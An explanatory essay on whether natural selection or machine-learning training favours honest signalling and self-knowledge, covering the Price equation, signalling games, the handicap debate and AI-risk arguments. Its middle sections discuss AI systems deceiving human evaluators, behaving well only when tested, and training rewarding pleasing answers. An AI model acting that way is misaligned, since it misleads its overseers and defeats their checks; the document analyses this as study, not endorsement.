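# Whether evolution or training selects for honest signalling and self-knowledge

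## What selection acts on, and what honesty and self-knowledge mean here

Natural selection makes heritable traits more common when their bearers leave more descendants. In machine learning, engineers train a model by repeatedly adjusting it to improve its score on some measure. Neither process has honesty or self-knowledge as its target. Yet many animals send signals that rivals and mates can rely on, people know a fair amount about themselves, and chatbots tell the truth much of the time. They also bluff, flatter and misjudge themselves. The question is when selection or training will produce agents that inform others truthfully and understand themselves accurately, and when it will produce the opposite.

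Honesty and self-knowledge go together in ordinary conversation, because someone has to know how he feels to tell you truthfully, but in other cases one can occur without the other.

### What the words mean

A signal is a trait or act that evolved, or was instilled by training, because it changes a receiver's behaviour. Mosquitoes find people by the carbon dioxide they breathe out, but breath is not a signal to mosquitoes, because it did not evolve to guide them. An honest signal reliably carries true information about its sender, whether or not the sender intends it to. In many frog species, large males croak at a lower pitch than small ones because they have bigger voice boxes, and a rival that hears a deep croak can avoid a fight he would probably lose. The croak is honest even if the frog has no idea of his own size.

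Lying requires more than sending a misleading signal. It is usually defined as asserting something you believe to be false in order to make the hearer believe it. The killdeer, an American bird, feigns injury to draw predators away from its nest. This is a dishonest signal, but the bird doesn't need any belief about its own health to send it.

People can be sincere and still be wrong about themselves. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) cites a survey in which 94% of academics placed themselves in the top half of their field. If the sample was representative, at least 44% of them were mistaken, and there is no reason to think they were lying. Hendrycks imagines the same gap between sincerity and accuracy in an AI system that must report truthfully whether it is working for the good of humans. If the system mistakenly believes a dangerous plan is safe, its honest report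 doesn't help its overseers.

Transparency is the degree to which others can read an agent's dispositions or reasoning, whether or not the agent chooses to report them. A card player whose hands shake when he bluffs is transparent to the other players, even if he tries to look calm and hasn't noticed the shaking himself.

Self-knowledge means accurate beliefs or reports about one's own states, abilities or dispositions, however one reaches them. Introspection is narrower because the state itself has to cause the report directly, rather than through outward behaviour or general knowledge. A man who counts the empty bottles in his kitchen and concludes that he drinks too much has gained self-knowledge, but not by introspection, since his neighbour could have counted the same bottles. When he reports a headache, he is introspecting. A language model's report that it makes arithmetic mistakes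 may be accurate, but the model may produce it only because its training text contained many complaints about chatbots and arithmetic.

### The Price equation

Fitness is the expected number of copies a type leaves. In training, the nearest counterpart is the score used to decide which changes to keep. Relative fitness, written w, is an individual's fitness divided by the population average, so an individual with a w of 1.1 is expected to leave ten per cent more copies than average.

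Around 1970 the population geneticist George Price found an equation for how the average of any trait changes from one generation to the next. Let z be the trait. It could be height or the pitch of a croak, or simply 1 for an honest individual and 0 for a deceiver. With z̄ for the average of z,

Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) + E(w Δz)

The left side of the equation is the change in the trait's average. The selection term, Cov(w, z), is the covariance of relative fitness with the trait. It is positive when individuals with more of the trait leave more copies, negative when they leave fewer, and zero when the two are unrelated. The transmission term, E(w Δz), is the average over all parents of Δz, the difference between a parent and its average offspring, multiplied by the parent's relative fitness. If offspring match their parents exactly, this term is zero and the total change is just Cov(w, z), as *The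 Price Equation Program* states. Mutation, bad copying and teaching all make the transmission term differ from zero.

The Price equation applies to more than genes. *Studying Language Change Using Price Equation and Pólya-urn Dynamics* applies it to languages, arguing that it covers genetics, learning and culture, and *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning* (2025) proposes a single law for learning algorithms and natural selection. The equation is this general because it assumes so little. *Price's equation made clear* explains that it follows from the definitions by rearranging the notation. It is therefore an identity and not a prediction, and whether it shows honesty spreading depends on the fitness values someone enters.

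If half of a population is honest with a fitness of 1.0, half deceives with a fitness of 1.1, and offspring behave as their parents did, then every hundred parents leave 50 honest offspring and 55 deceivers. The honest share falls from 50% to 50/105, or 47.6%. The equation gives the same answer. Average fitness is 1.05, the relative fitness of the honest is 1.0/1.05 = 0.952, and the covariance is 0.5 × 0.952 − 0.5 × 1 = −0.024, a loss of 2.4 percentage points. The losses compound, so the honest share is down to 28% after ten generations and below 1% after fifty.

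Meanwhile, the population's average fitness rises from 1.05 to about 1.052 in the first generation. Without mutation, selection can raise average fitness or leave it unchanged, but cannot lower it. Harris (2026) derives this result from the Price equation in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*. It is a version of a theorem that the statistician Ronald Fisher proved in 1930. A population can therefore lose its honesty while its average fitness steadily rises.

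Now suppose that receivers punish deceivers, so that a deceiver who is caught has a fitness of 0.5 instead of 1.1. If receivers catch a fraction p of all deceivers, a deceiver's expected fitness is 1.1(1 − p) + 0.5p = 1.1 − 0.6p, which is below the honest 1.0 when p exceeds one in six. If receivers catch one in five, the honest share rises to 50.5% in a generation. If they catch one in ten, deception still spreads, but more slowly. In general, selection favours honesty when the chance of being caught exceeds gain/(gain + loss), where both are measured against an honest individual's fitness (here 0.1 and 0.5). Selection can therefore favour honesty even when most deceivers escape, provided the penalty is heavy enough. These fitnesses are fixed for simplicity; signalling games cover the more realistic case in which payoffs change as receivers learn whom to believe.

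### Three ways a trait can appear

The simplest way for a trait to become common is that it pays. Honesty pays in the example once receivers catch enough deceivers.

A trait can also spread as a by-product, because it is correlated with another trait that raises fitness. The covariance in Price's equation does not distinguish this from a trait spreading because of its own effects. Suppose honesty has no effect on fitness, but a gene for better foraging adds 0.1 to a baseline of 1, and by an accident of ancestry 70% of the honest and 30% of the deceivers carry it. The honest then average 1.07 and the deceivers 1.03, so the honest share rises from 50% to about 51% in one generation. An observer who recorded only honesty and offspring would conclude that honesty raises fitness. They would discover the mistake when honesty and the foraging gene were no longer correlated and honesty stopped spreading.

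The remaining route is imitation, in which an agent copies the trait from a source that already has it. Imitation works through the transmission term. In the first example, nobody catches deceivers, so deception has its full advantage. If one in every 22 offspring of deceivers learns honesty from a teacher, this exactly offsets the loss to selection. The honest share then stays at 50% for as long as the teaching continues, even though deceivers still leave more offspring in every generation.

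An agent may be honest because honesty benefited it, because honesty came as a by-product of another trait, or because it was taught to be. Its honesty alone is therefore weak evidence that honesty was beneficial. The origin matters when circumstances change, since a new penalty or reward will affect honesty quite differently depending on how it arose.

### How a language model is trained

All three routes are open in the making of a language model, and imitation comes first. A language model is a neural network, a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values called parameters. In the first stage, pre-training, the network receives a stretch of text and gives a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. The penalty is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. If that probability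 was 50%, the penalty is 0.69, and if it was 1%, the penalty is 4.6. Gradient descent then calculates which way to change each parameter to reduce the penalty, and changes it slightly. After a vast number of these steps, the network continues a text much as its human author might have, whether that author was a careful scientist, a swindler or someone describing a headache.

Such a network predicts text, so it may continue a question with further questions instead of answering it. Post-training teaches it to answer, and engineers usually combine several methods. They can train the network on written examples of good answers, which is again imitation. They can collect preferences between pairs of answers, from people or from another model, and train the network to produce the kind of answer preferred. They can also let it attempt tasks, score each attempt (for example, by checking whether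 a program passes its tests or a sum is right), and raise the probability of whatever scored well.

The most obvious difference between training and natural selection is that engineers choose the criterion in training, while nobody chooses it in nature. Engineers can change the criterion if they dislike the results, but they can only use what they can measure, and measuring whether a statement looked true to the person rating it is different from measuring whether it is true.

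Evolution and training also act on different kinds of variation. Natural selection works on a population of organisms that differ, mostly in small ways, through mutation and recombination. A training run usually involves one network, which can produce many answers to the same question, and training can make some of those answers more likely and others less likely. Whole models also differ from one another, but companies and customers choose among them.

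Evolution and training also differ in how precisely they assign credit. A mutation's success depends on how the whole organism fares, which also depends on its other genes and on luck, so the mutation's own effect takes many generations to show. Gradient descent in pre-training is far more precise because it calculates each parameter's contribution to the error on each token. Training by reward lies somewhere between. In its simplest form, it gives a whole answer one score and raises or lowers the probability of all its tokens together. If a rewarded answer is correct but overconfident in tone, training reinforces both traits, and overconfidence spreads as a by-product, as honesty did alongside the foraging gene.

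Imitation plays a much larger part in training than in most of biology. Most animals pass on little of what they learn in a lifetime, whereas a language model starts out as a copy of human verbal habits. This may well help with honesty, because so much human text is an attempt to get something right. But it makes self-knowledge harder to detect. A model that writes "I'm not sure about this" may have copied the sentence from people who were not sure. An agent that introspected would use the same words, so the words alone cannot show that any state of the model caused them.

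### The dispute over the comparison

Researchers disagree about how much biology can teach us about AI, partly because they compare different things with evolution. Hendrycks, of the Center for AI Safety, compares it with competition among AI systems and the firms that build them. He starts from the biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection: individuals vary, later individuals resemble earlier ones, and some variants spread faster than others. He argues that AI systems meet all three. They differ in goals and abilities, and customers adopt some more than others. Resemblance doesn't require reproduction, since a new system can imitate an old one or reuse its data and design. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which draws heavily on Hendrycks, adds that developers already build their next models on today's most successful ones, while rivals copy them.

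Hendrycks adds that natural selection tends to produce selfish behaviour, meaning behaviour that spreads an agent's own information at the expense of others, whether or not the agent intends to be selfish. He concludes that the most influential AI systems will probably be selfish. Two of his supporting points matter more for honesty than this conclusion does. The first is that a product can spread by only appearing useful, as well as by being useful. The second is that a test cannot weed out deception in an agent that behaves well whenever it is tested. For example, Volkswagen installed software that lowered its cars' emissions during the official test and let them rise again on the road, so the regulation rewarded passing the test rather than keeping emissions low on the road.

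Marginal Revolution's *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?* (2023) objected that these arguments were only verbal, even though evolutionary biology and economics are full of formal models. Harris has since built a model in which AI systems design their own successors and humans decide how much computing power each line receives. Fitness need not rise in this model, but Harris proves that it converges on the highest reachable value if fitness has an upper bound and every program has at least some fixed chance of leaving a locked copy of itself, one that only ever produces more of the same. Under these conditions, if deceiving human evaluators adds to fitness, the population ends up maximising deception along with capability. The model is far from a forecast because it leaves out communication among AI systems and their reactions to human behaviour.

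In *The Selfish Machine?*, Boudry and Friederich grant that AI development can satisfy Lewontin's conditions but deny that much follows, because the conditions don't specify who does the selecting. Dogs satisfy them too, and breeders have made many dogs meek and obedient by killing the aggressive ones or keeping them from breeding. On this view, AI systems are domesticated because people decide which ones to develop and release, and people can be expected to reject systems that show signs of deceitfulness. Boudry and Friederich add that variation in AI comes largely from deliberate design, often in big leaps, and that companies borrow freely from one another, which mixes the lines of descent that Darwinian selection depends on. Market competition need not undermine this control. Airlines compete fiercely, yet flying has become much safer because passengers and regulators punish accidents.

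They do not claim that domesticated means safe, since some breeders want vicious dogs and an army may want lethal machines. They also agree with Hendrycks that selection for selfishness would be a grave danger if AI systems were to "go feral", copying themselves and competing for resources without human supervision.

The analogy with breeding works better for aggression than for honesty. Boudry and Friederich quote Darwin's remark that man can act only on "external and visible characters", and a breeder can see a dog bite, but a selector does not see a successful deception. They consider an AI system that understands the selection criteria and hides its motives, and give two replies. The first is that such a system would already have to be selfish, so the argument assumes what it set out to explain. The second is that a truly Darwinian build-up of selfishness would take many generations,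 during which designers could notice it and select against it. The first reply is fair, but it does not address misleading answers that have no motive behind them, which can still become common if raters cannot tell them from good answers and score them just as highly. The second rests on an assumption about how often designers notice, which is p in the worked example, and analogy cannot settle whether p is above or below the threshold.

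Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, gives another argument against the comparison. The "sharp left turn" is a forecast that AI systems will suddenly leap ahead in ability, as humans did after a long and slow evolution, and will outgrow the methods for controlling them. Pope replies that the human leap had a cause that AI training lacks. Evolution adjusts genomes once per generation, while each brain learns for a lifetime and then loses nearly everything it has learned when it dies. He estimates that a brain making two updates a second over twenty years makes about 1.2 billion updates for each step of evolution. Once culture let people pass on even a ten-thousandth of what they had learned, it outpaced biological evolution by a factor of roughly 100,000. AI developers do not run billions of learning steps inside each step of an outer process and then delete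 the learner, so they cannot produce a similar leap by starting to preserve what was being lost.

Pope uses the same structure to explain why people care about so much besides leaving descendants. He disagrees with those who read that mismatch as a warning that a system trained in one setting will pursue something different in another. Every brain learns afresh from its own surroundings, he argues, so ancestral and modern humans are separate training runs, and the mismatch is little evidence of how one trained model behaves after release. He proposes instead that training a model to do X in circumstance Y mainly makes it more likely to do things like X in circumstances like Y. He also holds that current models get their values much more from their training data than from their architecture, but he is less confident about models that learn from the output of other models, where the indirect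 effects may be harder to foresee.

For a single training run this seems right, and it means that the data and the rewards are better evidence about a model's honesty than the behaviour of lions or cuckoos. But the rule doesn't guarantee good behaviour. If raters reward pleasing answers in cases they cannot check, then by Pope's reasoning the model will give pleasing answers in similar cases. His argument also doesn't cover the process that worries Hendrycks, in which firms and customers decide which models to copy. A company could train each of its models on honest examples and still keep the ones that users liked best at each release.

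## When honest signals are stable

A signal lasts only if senders benefit from sending it and receivers benefit from responding to it. If receivers did better by ignoring it, they would stop responding, and senders would then have no reason to send it. Biologists and economists study this with signalling games, simple models in which a sender knows something that a receiver doesn't, and the receiver chooses an action after seeing the sender's signal. They look for equilibria, states in which no sender or receiver would do better by changing strategy alone. Whether an honest equilibrium exists depends first on how far sender and receiver want the same outcome.

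### Free talk and shared interests

Honesty is easiest to sustain when the signaller and the listener benefit from the same outcome, as in an example the philosopher David Lewis described in 1969. Suppose a lookout can see whether an eagle or a leopard is coming and can make two different calls that don't yet mean anything. A listener must either hide under a bush or climb a tree. Both get a payoff of 1 if the listener picks the right escape and 0 if not. If the two predators are equally common, guessing gives each of them 0.5 on average, while using a different call for each predator, correctly understood, gives them 1 every time. A false call would hurt the caller as much as the listener, so nobody has to enforce honesty. The two don't need to agree on a code beforehand. Catteeuw and Manderick (2016), in *Honesty and deception in populations of selfish, adaptive individuals*, cite several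 models in which perfect communication develops from random behaviour through selection or simple learning.

In 1982 the economists Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel analysed communication between two sides that want somewhat different things, when messages do not themselves affect either side's payoff. In the standard example, an adviser knows a number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely, and a decision-maker wants to choose an action equal to that number. The adviser would prefer an action that is higher by a small fixed amount, called his bias. Each loses the square of the distance between the action and their own ideal. The decision-maker cannot trust exact reports. If the bias is 0.1 and the number is 0.5, the adviser would report 0.6, the decision-maker would learn to subtract 0.1, and the adviser would then report 0.7.

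Vague reports can be stable. With a bias of 0.1, there is an equilibrium in which the adviser says "low" for numbers below 0.3 and "high" for the rest, and the decision-maker responds with the middle of the reported range, 0.15 or 0.65. An adviser whose number is exactly 0.3 would like an action of 0.4, which is equally far from both responses. He prefers to say "low" if his number is below 0.3 and "high" if it is above, so he has no reason to lie. With a bias of 0.05, the adviser can use up to three ranges, with boundaries at about 0.13 and 0.47. With a bias of 0.25 or more, no free message carries any information. At every bias, there is also an equilibrium in which the adviser's message is unrelated to his number and the decision-maker ignores it.

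*Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* adds a penalty for lying to Crawford and Sobel's model, which is the special case where the penalty is zero. Each further step away from the truth increases the adviser's penalty by more than the last. His messages therefore become a form of costly signalling, although telling the truth still carries the smallest penalty.

### The Sir Philip Sidney game

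Many animals fall between Lewis's lookout and an adviser with a large bias. A parent bird wants to feed a hungry chick, but a nearly full chick would like the food too. The biologist John Maynard Smith modelled this kind of conflict in 1991. He named the model after Sir Philip Sidney, the Elizabethan soldier and poet, who is said to have given away his water while dying because another man needed it more.

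A donor has something that cannot be divided, such as a piece of food. A beneficiary is either needy or healthy, and only he knows which. He can stay silent or send a signal that lowers his fitness by *c*, and the donor then gives him the food or keeps it. Before subtracting *c* for any signal, the beneficiary's fitness is 1 if he gets the food. If he doesn't get it, his fitness is 1 − *a* when he is needy and 1 − *b* when he is healthy, where *b* is smaller than *a*. The donor's fitness is 1 if she keeps the food and 1 − *d* if she gives it away.

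A donor who cared only about her own survival would never give. But because relatives share genes, a gene for generosity can spread when its carriers help their relatives. Biologists therefore calculate each player's inclusive fitness, which is the player's own fitness plus the other player's fitness multiplied by their relatedness, r. For a parent and child, r is 0.5.

Suppose the donor gives when she sees a signal and keeps the food when she doesn't. The beneficiary's inclusive fitness is then:

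| Beneficiary | Signals and gets the food | Stays silent and goes without |
|---|---|---|
| Needy | 1 − c + r(1 − d) | 1 − a + r |
| Healthy | 1 − c + r(1 − d) | 1 − b + r |

A needy beneficiary does better by signalling if 1 − c + r(1 − d) is larger than 1 − a + r, which simplifies to c < a − rd. A healthy one does better by staying silent if c > b − rd. Honest signalling therefore requires

b − rd < c < a − rd.

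The donor must also want to respond. When a needy beneficiary signals, she loses d by giving and he gains a, which is worth ra to her, so she gives if ra > d. When a healthy beneficiary stays silent, he would gain b from the food, so she keeps it if rb < d.

If r = 0.5, a = 0.8, b = 0.2 and d = 0.3, then ra is 0.4 and rb is 0.1. Because d lies between them, the donor does better to feed a needy beneficiary but not a healthy one, as honest signalling requires. The signal must also reduce the beneficiary's payoff by between 0.05 and 0.65. With no reduction, a healthy beneficiary would get 1.35 by begging and 1.30 by staying silent, so he would beg. With a reduction of 0.1, he would get 1.25 by begging, so he stays silent. A needy beneficiary still begs, because he gets 1.25 by begging and 0.70 without food.

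If b is 0.1 instead, b − rd is −0.05, and a free signal is honest. The healthy beneficiary would gain 0.1 from the food, but his relative's loss, weighted by their relatedness, is 0.15, so he doesn't want it and their interests no longer conflict, as in Lewis's game.

Free signals can also be honest in some conflicts. In *Signaling among relatives. III. Talk is cheap*, Bergstrom and Lachmann (1998) showed that the Sidney game allows honest free signals under very general conditions, and that all participants do better with them than with costly ones. Free signals are less precise because beneficiaries with similar needs share one signal, just as the adviser used "low" for every number up to 0.3.

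### Zahavi's handicap principle and Grafen's model

For decades most biologists believed roughly what the lower limit on c seems to prove, that honest signals must burden the signaller. The idea comes from Amotz Zahavi, who proposed in 1975 that a peacock's train is attractive because it is a burden, since a male who survives with it must be strong. Darwin had supposed that such ornaments spread despite the danger they bring, because they win mates. According to Penn and Számadó (2019), Zahavi came to believe that signals are wasteful, that a special kind of selection favours the waste, and that this "handicap principle" explains all animal signals. He never explained how the waste keeps signals honest.

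The economist Michael Spence had already published a related argument with a clearer mechanism. Employers can see whether an applicant has a degree but not how able the applicant is. If a degree takes much more effort for less able students, only able students will find it worthwhile, and employers can rely on it. In Spence's model, the signal's reliability depends on this difference in effort.

In 1990 the biologist Alan Grafen built a model that convinced most of his colleagues that honest signalling can be stable. In the model, males differ in quality, females see only the males' ornaments, and each male's ornament can depend on his quality. Grafen showed that honest signalling can be an equilibrium if enlarging an ornament reduces a low-quality male's fitness more than a high-quality male's.

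Suppose a strong male has a 90% chance of surviving with a short tail and 80% with a long one, while a weak male's chances are 60% and 30%. A short tail attracts two mates and a long one three. Fitness is survival multiplied by mates, so a long tail raises the strong male's fitness from 1.8 to 2.4 and lowers the weak male's from 1.2 to 0.9. Only strong males therefore grow long tails, so females can rely on a long tail as a sign of strength.

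The same example shows how little this supports Zahavi, because a handicap is neither necessary for an honest signal nor enough to produce one. If the long tail did not reduce the strong male's survival, his fitness would be 2.7 and the tail would be just as reliable, because the weak male would still lose by growing one. Suppose instead that a long tail reduces every male's survival by a tenth. Growing one then raises the weak male's fitness from 1.2 to 1.62, so he grows one too, and females learn nothing from tail length.

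Grafen nevertheless concluded that any character that signals quality must be a handicap. Penn and Számadó argue that he misread his own model. They think it supports a second hypothesis that Zahavi published in 1977, in which males adjust their ornaments to what their condition allows. Under this hypothesis, selection favours males that use resources efficiently on ornaments rather than wasting them.

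### The cost an honest sender pays

Számadó, Zachar and colleagues (2023) turned this criticism into a general result in *Honesty in signalling games is maintained by trade-offs rather than costs*. Suppose a chick asks its parent for an amount of food x, and let x̂ be the amount the parent would choose to give if she knew the chick's condition. B(x) is the benefit of the food to the chick. T(x), which they call the trade-off function, is every other effect of asking for x on the chick's fitness, good or bad. In the simplest version, the chick's fitness is B(x) + T(x).

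For honesty to be stable, the chick's fitness must peak exactly at x̂. Its slope there must be zero, and the curve must bend downwards on both sides. These two conditions hold for every trade-off function of the form

T(x) = D − B′(x̂)(x − x̂) − (½B″(x̂) + ε)(x − x̂)² + …

where B′ and B″ are the slope and curvature of the benefit and ε is any positive number. The second term cancels the chick's temptation to ask for a bit more. The third makes any small exaggeration or understatement a loss. D is what the signal costs or brings an honest chick, and neither condition restricts it. It can be negative (a costly signal), zero (a free one) or positive (a signal that would be worth sending even if the parent ignored it).

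For example, suppose each unit of food is worth 2 to the chick, the parent would give 3 units, and ε is 1. The chick's fitness is then 6 + D − (x − 3)². If it asks for 4 units, it gains 2 from the extra food but loses 3 through the trade-off, so exaggerating leaves it 1 worse off. This is true whether D is −2, 0 or +1, so a biologist who measured only D in honest chicks would not learn why they were honest.

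In Grafen's model, fitness is a product, B × T, because a male needs both to survive and to mate. The separation is less clean there because the slope and curvature that honesty requires now depend on D. But Számadó and colleagues find that free and beneficial honest signals also exist in this version. Grafen excluded them by assuming that costs rise with signal strength and that the worst males send no signal and incur no cost, so every male who does signal must incur one.

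Számadó and colleagues start with the honest outcome and work backwards to trade-offs that would support it. This proves that such trade-offs are mathematically possible, but researchers would have to measure whether real chicks face them. The proof's definition of honesty is also loose enough to allow equilibria in which two chicks with different needs beg equally loudly, so a parent who heard only the begging could not tell which chick needed more.

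### What defenders of costly signalling reply

Defenders of costly signalling theory usually say that it was always about the cost of lying. Biernaskie and colleagues, as quoted in *A general signalling theory* (Számadó, Zachar and Penn, 2025), say that its core is the potential cost of faking a signal, and that it covers honest signals that cost almost nothing. On this definition, the theory's defenders and critics agree about the mechanism. But the definition leaves out the distinctive claim of Zahavi's principle, that honest senders have to waste something.

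Számadó and colleagues answer that even the cost of lying is only half of the explanation. In the Sidney game, begging has the same cost for healthy and needy beneficiaries, and it is honest because the needy ones gain more from the food. Számadó's group therefore prefers the term "trade-offs", meaning how both the gains and the losses from signalling change with the strength of the signal and the sender's true condition.

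The two theories make different predictions. The handicap principle predicts honesty wherever signals are costly, and trade-off theory predicts it wherever the trade-off depends on the sender's condition. An experimenter can test them by varying whether signals are costly, free or beneficial, and separately whether the trade-off is the same for every sender or better for senders in good condition. *Condition-dependent trade-offs maintain honest signalling* reports a laboratory experiment of this kind with people. Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi (2025), in *Maynard Smith revisited*, support the handicap principle by citing an experiment with blue jays in which honesty disappeared when signals became less costly. But making all signals less costly also makes lies less costly, so this result fits both theories.

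In *The balance model of honest sexual signaling*, Fromhage and Henshaw (2022) keep the idea of costly signals but drop the handicap principle's claim that honest signals must be wasteful. If fitness is survival multiplied by mating success, selection favours a rough balance between the two. Suppose a strong male has ten units of resources to divide between survival and a mating ornament, a weak male has six, and fitness is one share multiplied by the other. The strong male does best with 5 × 5 = 25 and the weak one with 3 × 3 = 9. If the weak male put five units into his ornament to look strong, he would have one left for survival and a fitness of 5. Ornament size therefore matches strength, although neither male wastes anything.

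The balance model also helps show a weakness of the Sidney game, which adds and subtracts costs. Számadó and colleagues consider this unrealistic for most of biology. For example, an animal that dies cannot make up for its death by having attracted more mates. The exact limits on c therefore apply only to the Sidney game, though the reasoning behind them applies more widely.

### Unfakeable signals, punishment and repeated dealings

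Some signals, such as a large frog's deep croak, are honest because a sender in the wrong condition cannot produce them. Maynard Smith first called such signals revealing handicaps and later indices. A small frog cannot change his voice box, but a mutation could enlarge it without enlarging the rest of him. Biernaskie and colleagues therefore argue that physical links of this kind keep signals honest from day to day, and that selection preserves the links because breaking them would do the sender more harm than good. Számadó and colleagues agree that the links keep signals honest from day to day, but attribute the links' survival to trade-offs.

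Punishment harms bluffers but not honest signallers. In the worked Sidney game, a healthy beneficiary gains 0.05 by begging when begging is free. As with the punished deceivers in the Price equation example, a heavy enough penalty outweighs this gain even if most bluffers escape. Fraser (2012) argues that the prominent researchers of animal signals who decline to call signals kept honest by punishment costly are mistaken, while Penn and Számadó deny that punishment has anything to do with handicaps. Punishing takes effort and can be dangerous, so it will last only if the punisher also gains by it.

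Repeated encounters can keep signals honest without punishment, because a donor can stop believing a beneficiary who lies. Suppose beneficiaries are needy half the time and begging doesn't itself reduce fitness. If they are honest and the donor believes them, their inclusive fitness averages 1.325. If she never shares, it averages 1.0. A lie gains 0.05 once but puts 0.325 at risk in every later encounter. If the donor discovers each lie and never shares with the liar again, honesty gives beneficiaries higher fitness than lying as long as the chance of another encounter is above 0.05/(0.05 + 0.325), or about 13%. *Cheap talk when interests conflict* gives a more general model in which signals that barely reduce the signaller's fitness evolve between individuals with opposed interests, provided they meet repeatedly.

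Punishment and repeated dealings can deter a lie only if the receiver would discover it in time. An index, or a cost like c in the Sidney game, works even if the receiver never checks the signal.

### Partly honest signals

Most of these models compare complete honesty with no communication, but there are stable states in between. *Between cheap and costly signals* (Bergstrom, Zollman and Huttegger, 2013) studies equilibria in which signalling reduces the sender's payoff too little to keep everyone honest, but signals still carry some information.

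The Sidney game illustrates this if the numbers stay the same, with half of all beneficiaries needy, but begging costs only 0.02, less than the 0.05 that honesty requires. If the donor believed every beggar, all the healthy beneficiaries would beg too. She would then do better to give nothing, because a beneficiary loses 0.5 on average without the food, and preventing that loss is worth only 0.25 to her, while giving costs her 0.3. But beneficiaries would stop begging if donors never gave.

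In the partly honest equilibrium, the needy always beg, half of the healthy beg too, and the donor gives to 40% of those who beg. Two-thirds of beggars are then needy. Giving food to a beggar prevents an average loss of 0.6, which is worth 0.3 to the donor. She also loses 0.3 by giving, so she has no reason to give more or less often. A healthy beneficiary who begs has a 40% chance of gaining 0.05, an average gain of 0.02. He also loses 0.02 by begging, so he has no reason to beg more or less often.

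The signal is informative, because 67% of those who beg are needy, compared with 50% of all potential beneficiaries. In this version, though, the beneficiaries get the whole gain. The donor does slightly worse than if she never gave anything, because begging itself does her relatives some harm.

Quanta Magazine (2013) reports that the partly honest equilibrium is stable for both cheap and costly signals, and that simulated populations can reach it. Johnstone and Grafen had already described a Sidney game in which most senders are honest and a small minority cheat, in *Dishonesty and the handicap principle* (1993), and concluded that perfect honesty will almost never occur. This made it common to say that signals must be honest on average. Számadó and colleagues reject even this weaker claim, because receivers may keep responding to a signal that is usually false if ignoring a true one would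 harm them enough.

### Whether honesty emerges

Honest signalling can be a stable equilibrium that a population has no way of reaching. A beneficiary gains nothing by begging if donors ignore it, and donors gain nothing by listening for a signal that nobody sends, so both have to change at about the same time.

According to Quanta Magazine, Carl Bergstrom and colleagues found in 1997 that the cost needed to keep signals honest can be so high that senders and receivers would both do better if the signal had never evolved. In the worked example, whether they would do better depends on how common need is. When half of beneficiaries are needy, donors who hear no signals keep the food, and honest begging at a cost of 0.1 is better for both sides. When 80% are needy, donors who hear no signals do better to give to everyone than to no one. Giving without signals is then worth 1.35 to the beneficiary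 and 1.20 to the donor. Honest begging at a cost of 0.2 is still an equilibrium, although it is worth only 1.18 to the beneficiary and 1.16 to the donor.

*An Evolutionary Comparison of the Handicap Principle and Hybrid Equilibrium Theories* tested how often selection leads to costly honest signalling. It simulated 1,000 random versions of the Sidney game in which costly honesty is an equilibrium, starting each from 1,000 random mixtures of strategies and letting the more successful strategies spread for 10,000 generations. In almost half of the games, only an extremely small share of the starting mixtures led to honest signalling.

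Learning agents can also fail to develop honest signalling. Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi paired computer agents that learned by trial and error, and found that the most common result was a beneficiary who never signalled. Depending on the payoffs, the donor usually either always gave or never gave. They conclude that the game gives no incentive for honest signalling, but their experiment cannot show this, because the beneficiary in any one run was either always needy or never needy, so a signal gave the donor no information. Their argument from the payoffs also compares begging with silence while holding the donor's action fixed, although the only reason to beg is to change that action.

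Catteeuw and Manderick let need vary from one encounter to the next. They simulated 100 agents, each of which played about 10,000 times as sender and 10,000 times as receiver. An agent kept a running score for each option in each situation, usually chose the option with the highest score, and tried one at random 1% of the time. Half of the senders were needy. Without the resource, a needy sender died and a healthy one had an 80% chance of surviving. Giving the resource away reduced the receiver's own chance of survival to 80%. They varied how much signalling reduced the sender's chance of survival and how closely sender and receiver were related, and ran the simulation 100 times for each combination.

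In most of the area where honesty is stable, the agents never became honest. They usually settled on silent giving, which was at least as good as honesty for both sides and better for at least one. They became honest only near one corner of the area, at a cost of about 0.15 and a relatedness of about 0.24, where no other equilibrium had this advantage over honesty. Catteeuw and Manderick infer that an equilibrium's value to both sides predicts what agents will learn better than its stability does. This fits their results, but neither selection nor trial and error favours an outcome because it benefits both sides, so the pattern may not hold outside this family of games.

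The agents also reached partial honesty where complete honesty is unstable. At a cost of 0.1 and a relatedness of 0.25, needy senders nearly always signalled and healthy ones bluffed about half the time. Donors ignored silence and gave to about 90% of those who signalled. Catteeuw and Manderick describe this as an equilibrium, but their payoffs suggest it was only near one. A donor should give only if at least 86% of signallers are needy, and with half of the healthy senders bluffing, only 67% are. The donors gave too readily, perhaps because both sides were still adjusting to each other.

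In the simulations, bluffing was most common at a relatedness of about 0.3 and became rarer as relatedness fell towards 0.2, even though the two sides had less in common. The partly honest equilibrium explains this, because a donor who cares less about the beneficiary needs to be surer that he is needy before she gives. In the worked example, lowering relatedness from 0.5 to 0.4 raises the share of beggars who must be needy from 67% to 92%, which reduces the share of healthy beneficiaries who can bluff from one in two to one in eleven. When relatedness fell further still in the simulations, donors stopped giving even to the needy, and the signalling stopped.

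## What animals, people and evolved robots signal

Trade-off theory explains honest signalling by what a liar would lose, while the handicap principle explains it by what honest senders waste. Biologists can measure waste by studying animals that signal honestly, but to measure a liar's losses they usually have to make an animal lie, which is much harder. As a result, a lot of the field evidence is about waste.

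### Begging chicks, peacocks and paper wasps

Nestlings gape, call and stretch when a parent arrives with food, but begging calls take far less energy than biologists often assumed. *Condition-dependent trade-offs maintain honest signalling*, by Számadó and colleagues, cites evidence going back to 1996, when J. P. McCarty published a study of the energy that nestling songbirds use in begging. This low energy use is a problem for the idea that chicks are honest because begging exhausts them. It is less of a problem for the Sidney game, where a cost just above 0.05 was enough in the worked example. A chick can also lose more than energy. Loud calls may attract predators, and a chick that takes more than it needs deprives siblings that share its genes.

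The peacock's train is the most famous supposed handicap. Számadó and colleagues cite studies in which the train did not hinder movement, and in which males with longer trains took off faster. Strong males may both grow longer trains and take off faster, so this doesn't show that a long train helps a male to fly. It also doesn't show what a weak male would lose by growing a long one.

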